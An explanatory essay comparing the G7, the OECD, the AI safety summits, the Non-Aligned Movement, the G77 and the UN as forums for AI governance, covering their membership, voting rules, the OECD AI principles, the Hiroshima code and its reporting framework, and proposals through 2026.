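# The Non-Aligned Movement, the G7, the OECD, the AI summits and the UN as forums for AI governance

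## Who belongs to the forums that discuss AI rules

International AI governance is the attempt by states to agree on how companies and governments should develop and use artificial intelligence, including which tests developers should run, what governments should tell each other about accidents, and which uses to forbid. Most of what they have agreed so far is soft law, meaning public promises that no court enforces. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that only a few states take part continuously in the main efforts. Which states attend matters a good deal because, according to the same paper, states still decide the agenda and the final text more than companies or campaign groups do.

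The first agreements came from groups of mostly rich countries. The OECD, a group of market economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7 later issued its own texts, and in 2023 Britain hosted the first of a series of AI summits. These are small-group forums, in which existing members admit newcomers or a host chooses the guests. The UN General Assembly is a universal forum, open to every state on equal terms. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) falls between the two. Its 121 mostly developing member states make up more than half the world's countries, but it began as a group for states outside the great powers' military blocs. Most states of the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, have no seat in the small groups. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the UN or the NAM would do better, especially on the dangers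 of the most capable systems.

### The G7, the OECD and the Bletchley summit

The G7 (Group of Seven) is a yearly meeting of the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission represent the European Union at it. Six of the seven countries first met in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until the others excluded it in 2014 for annexing Crimea.

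Countries cannot apply to join the G7. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the group has no legal existence and no permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates, and the country holding it hosts the meetings, pays for them and decides which other countries to invite. The G7 Research Group, based at the University of Toronto, describes the host's traditional job as helping the members reach consensus. The seven members then issue a communiqué or a leaders' statement, which commits them politically but not legally.

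The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a more formal body, with a founding treaty, a staff and many committees. It had 20 founding members in 1960 and has 38 members today, by its own count. Eight more countries are in accession talks: Argentina, Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Indonesia, Peru, Romania and Thailand.

Joining the OECD takes years. A candidate needs the approval of 25 committees, each of which reviews its laws and policies in one field, and then the consent of the OECD Council, where the members sit. Romania had 21 of the 25 approvals by February 2026, according to Dumitrescu's *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary* (2026). Croatia, which opened talks in 2022, had also completed 21 committee reviews when a delay linked to the United States held it up in the Trade Committee. Croatia's economy minister blamed trade friction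 between the EU and Washington and denied any fault in the bid, according to Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026). If the minister is right, a dispute between other governments can delay a candidate even when it meets the standards.

Article 5 of the OECD's founding convention, as reproduced by the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex, lets the organisation make decisions that bind all its members, make recommendations, and enter into agreements with members and outsiders. Article 6 gives each member one vote and requires mutual agreement, so a single objection blocks a text, but an abstention does not. In practice, the members mostly use recommendations. The AI principles are a recommendation, so they carry a strong political commitment but no legal force.

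The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was an event rather than an organisation, and the British government drew up the guest list. Twenty-eight countries, including Britain, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models. The summit had no charter or voting rule, and the declaration created no legal duties. The hosts of the later summits in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026) each drew up their own guest list.

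### The UN General Assembly

All 193 UN member states sit in the General Assembly. To join, a state needs a recommendation from the Security Council and then a two-thirds vote of the Assembly, so any of the five permanent Council members can veto an applicant. Palestine, a full member of the NAM, is only an observer at the UN because the United States vetoed its application in 2024.

Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. Important questions, such as those on peace and security, need two-thirds of the votes and others a simple majority, but the Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus, without a vote. Its first two resolutions on AI, both from 2024, are recommendations, as are all its resolutions outside matters such as the UN's own budget. The UN AI Advisory Body, an expert group that worked for the Secretary-General from October 2023, reviewed 29 other documents on AI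 from the UN and related organisations and found none that was binding. So the UN has no advantage over the G7 in legal force, but its universal membership lets it claim wider consent.

Broad agreement takes time to reach. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI's rules. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she began her answer by saying the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states".

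### The Non-Aligned Movement

In April 1955 the leaders of 29 Asian and African countries, many of them newly independent, met in Bandung, Indonesia. They agreed on ten principles, including respect for sovereignty, the equality of large and small nations, and non-interference in other countries' affairs. The Non-Aligned Movement (2024) still lists a version of all ten as its founding principles in an annex to the final document of its summit in Kampala, Uganda. The movement itself dates from September 1961, when it held its first summit in Belgrade on the initiative of Yugoslavia's president, Josip Broz Tito. Tito's best-known co-founders were Jawaharlal Nehru of India and Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt.

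What non-alignment required is more exact, and more forgiving, than the name suggests. A preparatory meeting in Cairo in June 1961 set five tests, which NTI's *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* lists (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a US non-profit):

- The country follows an independent policy based on the coexistence of states with different political systems, or shows a trend towards one.
- It consistently supports movements for national independence.
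- It belongs to no multilateral military alliance that arose from the conflicts of the great powers.
- If it has a bilateral military agreement with a great power, or belongs to a regional defence pact, that agreement must not be one made deliberately in the context of those conflicts.
- The same goes for any foreign military base on its soil.

Non-alignment differs from Swiss neutrality because a member could take sides on any question, and the second test obliged it to take sides on colonial rule. It could also buy a great power's weapons and host its troops, as long as the arrangement was not part of the Cold War contest. No one was designated to judge that, and today's membership shows how loosely the tests apply. The Kampala list includes the Philippines, which has had a mutual defence treaty with the United States since 1951; Bahrain, which hosts a US fleet; and Belarus, which belongs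 to a Russian-led military alliance.

The NAM has no charter and no permanent secretariat. A new country takes the chair at each summit, in principle every three years, and its foreign ministry and mission in New York do the administrative work. Uganda holds the chair from 2024 to 2027, according to IISD's *Non-Aligned Movement Reaffirms Multilateralism, Inclusive Trading System*. Between summits, a Coordinating Bureau of ambassadors at the UN coordinates the working groups. New members need the consent of existing ones. The NAM decides by consensus, which it takes to mean substantial agreement rather than unanimity, so in principle one member cannot block a text, although it could in the OECD. The NAM's texts, including those on AI, are statements of position that bind neither members nor outsiders.

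### The Group of 77, and who speaks on what

The Group of 77 resembles the NAM but is larger. In 1964, at the first UN Conference on Trade and Development, 77 developing countries formed the group to bargain together on economic questions. It now has 134 members. It lists China among them, but the Chinese government considers itself a supporter, not a member, so the group negotiates as "the G77 and China". Only developing countries can join, and the existing members agree on whom to admit. The chair rotates among regions each year. Members settle on a common position by consensus, and the chair's diplomats argue for it on behalf of all. This position is not legally binding, and a member that dislikes it can still vote its own way.

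At the UN, the NAM speaks on politics and disarmament, while the G77 speaks on trade, finance and development, and on technology when it comes up under those headings. Indonesia read out the NAM's statements each year from 2018 to 2021 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. The statements were mostly about nuclear weapons, but by 2021 they also covered threats in cyberspace. The NAM also submitted ten working papers, by NTI's count, before a 2019 preparatory meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A Joint Coordinating Committee has linked the two groups since 1994. Their subjects overlap, since the NAM also has a standing committee on economic cooperation and its Kampala document covers drug trafficking and corruption. Their membership overlaps so much that one government can lead both. Uganda took over both chairs in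 January 2024, according to The Diplomatic Society's *NAM calls for Equitable and Just Global Order*.

Civilian AI has reached the UN mainly as a matter of development and digital policy, so developing countries have bargained over it through the G77. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, where he wrote *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. Military AI goes to the First Committee, where the NAM speaks. The dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, are a security problem that comes out of civilian products, so neither group is the obvious one to negotiate over them.

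### How far the memberships overlap

The annex to the Kampala document names all 121 NAM members, so readers can check how many also belong to the other forums. Some accounts of the summit, including IISD's, give 120 members. The 18 observer states in the last column come from the list kept by NAM CSSTC, the movement's centre for technical cooperation in Jakarta.

| Forum or text | Countries | NAM members | NAM observers |
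|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| OECD | 38 | 2 (Chile, Colombia) | 2 (Costa Rica, Mexico) |
| OECD AI principles, all adherents in December 2023 | 46 | 5 (the two above, Egypt, Peru, Singapore) | 5 (the two above, Argentina, Brazil, Ukraine) |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | 28 | 10 (Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates) | 3 (Brazil, China, Ukraine) |
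| UN General Assembly | 193 | 120 (all except Palestine) | 18 |

The Bletchley summit was much more mixed than the G7 or the OECD, as just over a third of the countries there belonged to the NAM. But 111 of the NAM's 121 members were absent, and the ten that came were not typical. They included Singapore and two rich Gulf monarchies, and only one of the ten, Rwanda, is on the UN's list of least developed countries.

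Two OECD members, Chile and Colombia, also belong to the NAM, which in practice does not require members to leave when they join the OECD. The number could rise to five if Indonesia, Peru and Thailand complete their accession to the OECD.

China, Brazil, Russia and Mexico are observers in the NAM, so they may attend its meetings but have no part in its decisions. Serbia, whose capital hosted the first summit, is also an observer. Among countries with large AI industries, India is a full member, as are smaller but wealthy investors such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The NAM cannot speak for China, and a bloc that wanted China's backing would more naturally work through the G77.

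### The UN's count of who takes part

The figure that critics of the small groups cite most often comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body picked seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states had endorsed each one. They were:

- the OECD AI principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil (2019)
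- the group that drafted an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that work together on AI policy (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven states were party to all seven initiatives, and 118 were party to none. Of the 75 that had joined at least one, 21 had joined only one and 23 had joined two. The 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African Group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia and Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in its Latin America and Caribbean group, and only one of the 23 in its Eastern European group. None were in the group that covers Western Europe, North America and Australasia.

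The seven states that took part in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. One of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in all seven. Without that statement in the sample, more than seven states might well have topped the list. The count of 118 states that took part in none does not have this weakness, because several of the initiatives involved groups much wider than the G7.

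The count depends on what the body chose to leave out. It excludes purely regional work and the UN's own texts, which are the two General Assembly resolutions and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. It also doesn't credit member states when the European Union or the African Union took part as a whole. The sample stops in mid-2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

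The UN sample leaves out much regional work on AI policy. For its *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026), the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge collected 327 official AI policy documents from 2015 to 2024, issued by the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum and the G20. Of these four, only the G20 is in the UN sample. The documents don't prove that anyone's conduct changed, but they show that Ghana or Vietnam may have done a fair amount of work on AI policy with its neighbours and still be among the states that took part in "none". The 118 is best read as the number of states missing from agreements between regions.

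### Members, guests and drafters

Endorsing a text is also different from writing it, and the UN count measures endorsement. The background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) illustrates the difference by describing how the OECD made its AI principles. In May 2018 the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to set up an expert group. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned their paper into a draft and approved it in March 2019, and the Council adopted it that May. Non-members could sign up afterwards, and eight had done so by December 2023, according to the OECD (2024): Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Those eight were already committed to the principles when the Council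 revised them in May 2024, but only OECD members vote in the Council.

Invited guests have fewer rights than members. France invited six NAM members to the G7 summit of 2019: Burkina Faso, Chile, Egypt, India, Rwanda and South Africa. Canada invited four in 2025: India and South Africa again, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. None of them gained a place in the G7's preparatory work the following year, because each presidency draws up its own guest list. The NAM has stricter rules for its guests, who include Canada, France and Germany. According to NAM CSSTC's *Guest Observer*, they may attend only the opening and closing ceremonies and have no right to join the deliberations. The guests at the Bletchley summit endorsed its declaration, but the list of endorsers does not show who proposed which sentence.

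Even full members aren't guaranteed much influence over the wording. Senior officials negotiated and finalised the NAM's Kampala document on 15 and 16 January 2024, before ministers and then leaders took it up, according to Sri Lanka's Foreign Ministry. The document has 1,383 numbered paragraphs. Two eight-hour days would have allowed about 40 seconds for each, too little to debate most of them, so much of the wording must have been settled beforehand. Most of the bargaining probably took place in the Coordinating Bureau, the ambassadors' committee in New York, whose reference number the document carries. That favours members with enough diplomats in New York to follow the negotiations.

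## The case for small groups: the G7 and the OECD

To control what an AI developer does, a government needs some legal authority over it, and outside China the governments with the strongest authority belong to the G7. On 12 June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend two of its most advanced systems. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), the company switched them off worldwide and without notice. A vote in the UN General Assembly could not have forced it to do so.

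The case for starting with few members builds on this kind of power. States that host or regulate the developers can implement their agreements through their own laws. A larger assembly of states without such companies might write a better rule, but it would have to persuade someone else to enforce it. Similar countries should also agree faster, and once they have a text, others can adopt it. The G7 Research Group made a bold version of this last claim in a December 2025 paper, which credits Canada with leading "the G7's and thus the global governance of AI" since 2018. Inferring global leadership from leadership of the G7 requires evidence that G7 agreements shape what other countries do.

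The small groups have worked quickly. The OECD took a year from deciding to set up an expert group to finishing its principles, and the G7 took about seven months to produce its code of conduct for developers. UNESCO, to which nearly every country belongs, took two years to produce its recommendation on AI ethics, from November 2019 to November 2021. The small groups were faster by only a year or so, and UNESCO's text is much longer.

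The other six G7 members had no part in the United States' order of 12 June, so the power to switch off a model is a weaker argument for the G7 than it looks. Their membership matters only if they can influence how Washington uses that power, or if they regulate developers themselves.

### The OECD principles and the definition of an AI system

The OECD's Recommendation contains ten principles. Five are for anyone who develops or runs AI: inclusive growth and well-being, respect for human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. The other five are for governments, which should fund research, support the data and computing that AI needs, adapt their regulation, train workers and cooperate across borders. All ten are short and general, and each government decides how to apply them.

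The May 2024 revision put more weight on safety, privacy, intellectual property and information integrity, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. On safety, the revised text calls for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is the closest the principles come to addressing the concern that people might lose control of an advanced system. They don't define when a system has become too risky or require anyone to show that the shutdown mechanism works.

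The OECD's definition of an AI system has had more legal effect than its principles. It currently covers any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce results that can affect the physical world or a digital one. Those results may be predictions, decisions, recommendations or content, such as text and images. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. The 2019 version covered only objectives defined by humans and did not mention content. The OECD Council approved the new wording on 8 November 2023 to keep the definition accurate as generative AI spread.

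Lawmakers used both versions of the OECD's definition of AI. The US Congress copied the 2019 wording almost unchanged into its National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had its own definition, tied to a list of programming techniques. Negotiators dropped the list and, in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition, agreed on wording very close to the new version. The definition in the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is even closer. A company that sells in several of these places can mostly rely on one analysis of whether its product counts as AI.

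But these examples provide little evidence about whether countries outside the OECD would adopt its wording. The United States and 22 of the EU's 27 member states belong to the OECD, so most of the governments concerned were adopting wording they had already approved there.

### From the OECD to the G20

The G20 gives a better test, because eight of its member countries are outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The OECD Council adopted its Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD principles, on 22 May 2019. Less than three weeks later, the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, and attached AI principles to their statement. The G20 leaders welcomed these at the Osaka summit at the end of June. The OECD describes the G20 principles as "drawn from the Recommendation", and their wording is nearly identical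 to that of the OECD principles.

Japan chaired the G20 that year and had already approved the text as an OECD member, which helps to explain the speed.

Argentina and Brazil also signed up to the OECD principles directly. The other six non-members did not, and four of those six (India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) belong to the NAM. Within a month, then, wording that market economies wrote had reached China, Russia and several leading developing countries. In September 2026, under a US presidency hostile to new AI rules, a text on AI skills that G20 ministers adopted at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, still cited the principles as part of the group's earlier work (G20, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *OECD updates AI principles* (2024), a law firm's briefing, says the principles have also fed into UN work.

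The wording spread, but the G20 principles are voluntary and did not require governments to report on what they had done about them. This made the principles easy to accept, so their acceptance is weak evidence that a small group could spread a rule that burdens governments.

### What the later adopters could refuse

Critics of this route object that the countries that later adopted the text had no part in drafting it. India and South Africa had no vote in the OECD Council, and the text was already finished when it reached Tsukuba. Whoever writes the first draft chooses which problems it covers, and the OECD's draft has little on, for example, who owns the computing power or how countries should share the gains from AI.

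Defenders can reply that each of these countries could have said no. The G20 works by consensus, so an objection from China or India alone would have blocked the text. The ministers also used some of this freedom in 2019, when they "supported" the OECD's five principles for developers and users but only "took note" of its five recommendations to governments, which in diplomatic language means that they acknowledged the recommendations without committing to them.

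Rejecting or weakening a finished draft works best for large countries and voluntary texts. Even then, a government that can only respond to a draft has less influence than one that can propose a paragraph. For a small country, refusing matters less once the wording is in someone else's law. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. A Kenyan firm with European customers therefore has to work with the Act's definition of an AI system, which came from the OECD, even if Kenya's government disagrees with it.

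### The Hiroshima code and its reports

The G7 went beyond principles and addressed developers directly. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, some months after ChatGPT had made generative AI famous. By December their digital ministers had adopted a package whose main parts were guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The code's 11 actions for developers include identifying and reducing risks before and after release, publishing their systems' capabilities and limits, sharing information about incidents, protecting their models from theft, labelling AI-generated content and helping to write technical standards.

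The code is more specific about dangerous capabilities than most international texts of its time. It tells developers to look for risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It also recommends testing by independent outsiders.

The code had no means of showing whether anyone followed it. In March 2024 the G7 ministers, meeting in Italy, promised to develop one, and the group then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor the code's voluntary application, as UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework in February 2025. A company answers 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The sections cover how the company:

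- identifies and tests for risks
- manages risks and secures its systems
- documents what its systems can and cannot do
- organises its internal governance and handles incidents
- marks AI-generated content
- invests in safety research
- tries to spread the benefits of AI

The first round brought in 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, with questions sorted by whether an organisation builds models, builds applications or only uses them. By the end of November, the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026. Ten came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Only one, from Infosys of India, came from a NAM country. Few of the organisations that reported develop frontier models, and the list includes the Paris public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea.

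| Developer | Report in 2025 | Report in 2026, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The OECD's list leaves the name of one American company blank in each year. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Google among the first year's reporters, so the missing company is very likely Google both times. If so, all of Bitter's "big three" (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have reported twice. That would be a success for a voluntary scheme.

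Companies face no penalty for failing to report. More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but only about 20 of them had a report on the list six months later. Amazon, Mistral and the Japanese investor SoftBank were among those that had pledged but had no report listed. The OECD publishes companies' answers without reviewing or verifying them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. The framework's only check on compliance is that outsiders can read what companies choose to write.

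Their reports often lack detail. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and a survey of 110 people who work on AI. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most did not separate measures already in use from planned ones, and companies that described safety tests rarely gave error rates or scores. Some big model developers mostly linked to documents they had already published, so companies with much to disclose sometimes disclosed less in the report itself than small firms did. The reports lack detail partly because many of the questions cover whether an organisation does something but not how.

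The G7 has so far left reporting to goodwill, and a stricter scheme would meet resistance. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations and proposed a system for scoring the reports, but participants objected. Bogen and colleagues themselves suggest that governments should favour companies with good reports when they buy AI or hand out funding. This would use the G7 governments' power as large customers, which is what makes small groups attractive.

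Eligibility rules also limit who can report. Bogen and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that a reporting organisation had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that had signed up to the OECD principles. China meets none of these conditions, so its developers could not report.

### What newcomers to the small groups received

The G7 and the OECD have both tried to address the complaint about their membership. Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 for governments that support the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the group as of January 2026, and 27 companies and international organisations in a parallel group. The G7's digital ministers welcomed more developing countries into the Friends Group in their May 2026 declaration.

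These governments joined after the G7 had finished the principles and the code. Membership lets them meet, exchange experience and encourage their companies to report. It does not give them a seat in the G7, whose members would negotiate any change to the code. A company's eligibility to report does not depend on whether its country has joined.

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a proposal that Canada and France promoted in the G7. It began in 2020 with 15 members, which ran joint research projects on AI policy. In July 2024 its members agreed in New Delhi to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The combined partnership had 44 countries on an equal footing: all 38 OECD members and six others (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore).

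That equality covers the partnership's own programme of work, so Senegal can help decide what the partnership studies. The merger is also why Infosys could file a report even though India had not signed the OECD principles. But the principles still belong to the OECD Council, so the six gained a say in the research but not in the wording of the principles.

Guests at the G7's 2026 summit in Evian, France, were in a similar position. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), but it describes itself as the outcome of discussion between G7 members, who had benefited from exchanges with their partners.

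### The G7 and the G20 in 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, during France's presidency. In their declaration, they acknowledged that people might misuse AI for hacking or to develop chemical, biological and radiological weapons (G7, 2026). They promised to discuss with the OECD and an international network of government testing bodies how to make different methods of risk assessment easier to compare. Most of the declaration concerns open models, small businesses, energy use and the safety of children online. It does not mention loss of human control over AI.

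The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the US order to Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them for a working session. According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal session of the summit only once before, in 2011. The economic statement had one paragraph on frontier AI. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss its risks, and a group of cyber experts to share information and good practice. Bitter reports that they also agreed on impartial evaluations of AI models and common standards for assessing them, an agreement that would matter more if the members followed it up.

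Much of the talk at Evian was about access, including a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, as reported in techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The suspension had shown the other six how much they depended on Washington, so they asked for assured supply while spending on their own alternatives. This fits the idea that a small group quickly brings together powerful countries and the countries they affect. It also shows that the United States decides inside the G7 and the others bargain over the terms, rather than all seven writing rules as equals.

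The G20 is a wider group, but its direction depends heavily on which country chairs it. In September 2025, under South Africa's presidency, the chair of its AI task force called for the "meaningful participation of all nations" in shaping AI (G20, *Chair's Statement*, 2025). A year later the United States held the presidency, and a White House official said it would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

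The ministers who met at Chapel Hill on 1 and 2 September largely agreed. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they called on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies. MeriTalk reported that they also preferred existing rules for each sector to new requirements. A companion text set nine AI objectives, all about skills, training and adoption. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

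China agreed to the joint statement. But its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting standards on AI, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a report in the Chinese business press. A group that includes every major AI power can therefore reach consensus, but in 2026 its members agreed that each country should choose its own approach to AI.

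### Britain's plan for its G20 year

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to reverse this. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

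- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three resemble commitments in existing texts. The OECD principles call for ways to override a harmful system, and the Hiroshima code covers incident reports and outside testing. A Manchester Compact would be new if China, India and Saudi Arabia endorsed such commitments alongside the G7, or if it required developers to do what the code only suggests. Britain has not yet said which it intends. A foreign office minister told Parliament in late November that the full G20 priorities would follow the leaders' summit in Miami in December, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial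 Intelligence* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish proposed international standards before the summit.

The plan needs both the United States and China, according to *How the UK should push for safer AI*, from the London think tank Chatham House (Krasodomski, 2026). US support looks hard to get. Stan (2026) writes in *'Rise to this moment'* that Donald Trump rejects the kind of global AI rules Burnham wants, and G20 ministers have just endorsed national sovereignty in AI. Britain could not easily move the idea to the G7 either, because the United States holds the G7 presidency in 2027.

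The G20 can sometimes act without the United States. *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*, from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, recounts that the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and the other leaders still adopted a declaration, which included a passage on responsible AI. Britain could try to get its compact adopted the same way. The compact would then have the support of China and much of the developing world, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would answer to a government that had not signed.

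## The case for the United Nations: what the Summit of the Future agreed on AI

Most countries use AI models that foreign companies built, and most have no seat in the G7 or the G20. Supporters of the UN think it is unfair to leave these countries out of writing the rules for AI, and impractical because rules for a global technology will need their cooperation. In September 2024 the UN's members met in New York for the Summit of the Future and adopted a broad political agreement, the Pact for the Future. In its annex on digital technology, the Global Digital Compact, they promised to set up two UN bodies on AI.

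### The argument for a forum open to every state

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence made the fullest case for the UN in its final report, published days before the summit. The body argues that a general-purpose model released in one country soon has users in many others, but each government's laws stop at its own border. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, made the same point in UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance*: "AI's impact is global, but its governance is not." The body adds that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over what people do with their models than most countries have alone.

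The advisory body also argued that people affected by a technology should have a say in decisions about it, and that leaving them out distorts the agenda. It listed subjects that matter to some regions but rarely come up in the main small-group initiatives, including access to computing power, control of training data, and AI in armed conflict.

A forum with more members might not pay more attention to the dangers of frontier AI, though. In May 2024 the UN polled 348 AI experts in 68 countries for the advisory body. The share who were concerned or very concerned was 78 per cent for damage to the reliability of information, 74 per cent for inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power, and under half for unintended harms, the category closest to losing control of a system. The poll covered experts rather than governments and asked only about the next 18 months, so it is a rough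 guide to what a universal forum would discuss.

The argument about compliance matters most for dangerous systems. If governments one day agree to ban building certain kinds of AI, the advisory body expects the ban to be enforceable only with worldwide support and monitoring. Otherwise a developer could move to a country that had never accepted the ban, and governments that feared losing business might weaken their own rules.

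This argument is less convincing for the most capable systems today. The advisory body acknowledged that the cost of any given AI system falls over time while the cost of the most advanced ones rises. Few countries can host a frontier developer, so an agreement among them would cover most of the danger for now. But a capability that only they can afford this year will be cheaper later, and a ban on it would then need many more governments. The UN's advantage therefore grows with time, which is a reason to start early on institutions that take years to build. Wide membership still does not guarantee compliance, since a government can join a consensus and then ignore it.

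The advisory body made seven recommendations:

- a scientific panel to report each year on AI's capabilities and risks, and at short notice on new dangers
- a twice-yearly policy dialogue, at which governments could also report serious AI incidents voluntarily
- an exchange for technical standards
- a network of centres offering training, computing power and data
- a global fund for AI
- a framework for the use of training data
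- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

The advisory body considered an international AI agency but decided against proposing one for now. During its consultations, some organisations had asked for a new body with "muscle and teeth". Others replied that monitoring and enforcement would first require a treaty, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. The advisory body chose to focus on near-term risks and wrote that its calculations might change if the dangers became more acute.

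### Hopes and doubts before the summit

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the summit in a 2021 report, *Our Common Agenda*. A year later the General Assembly decided that governments would agree on a Pact by consensus beforehand, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024).

In January 2024, Guterres took the idea to the NAM summit in Kampala. In his speech, *Global Affluence Depends on Peace*, he called the coming summit "a unique opportunity to consider reforms to the institutions of global governance". He mentioned AI once, when describing his New Agenda for Peace, a set of proposals on conflict that included measures to manage the threats from autonomous weapons and AI. The rest of the speech was about Gaza, debt, development and the Security Council. Guterres presented AI to the NAM as a security problem, whereas the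 Compact would treat it as a matter of development and digital policy.

Two General Assembly resolutions that year gave supporters grounds for optimism. In March the Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted one led by China on helping countries build AI capacity. Both passed without a vote, and each power supported the other's text, though neither resolution covers military AI.

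The American resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, while the Chinese one concentrates on training, technology and finance for developing countries. The Chinese text also calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's complaints about American limits on chip exports. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the British campaign group Global Partners Digital asked the Compact's drafters to build on the March resolution. The advisory body took the two resolutions as a sign that the leading AI nations accepted the need for wider representation, but they are only recommendations and required little of their sponsors.

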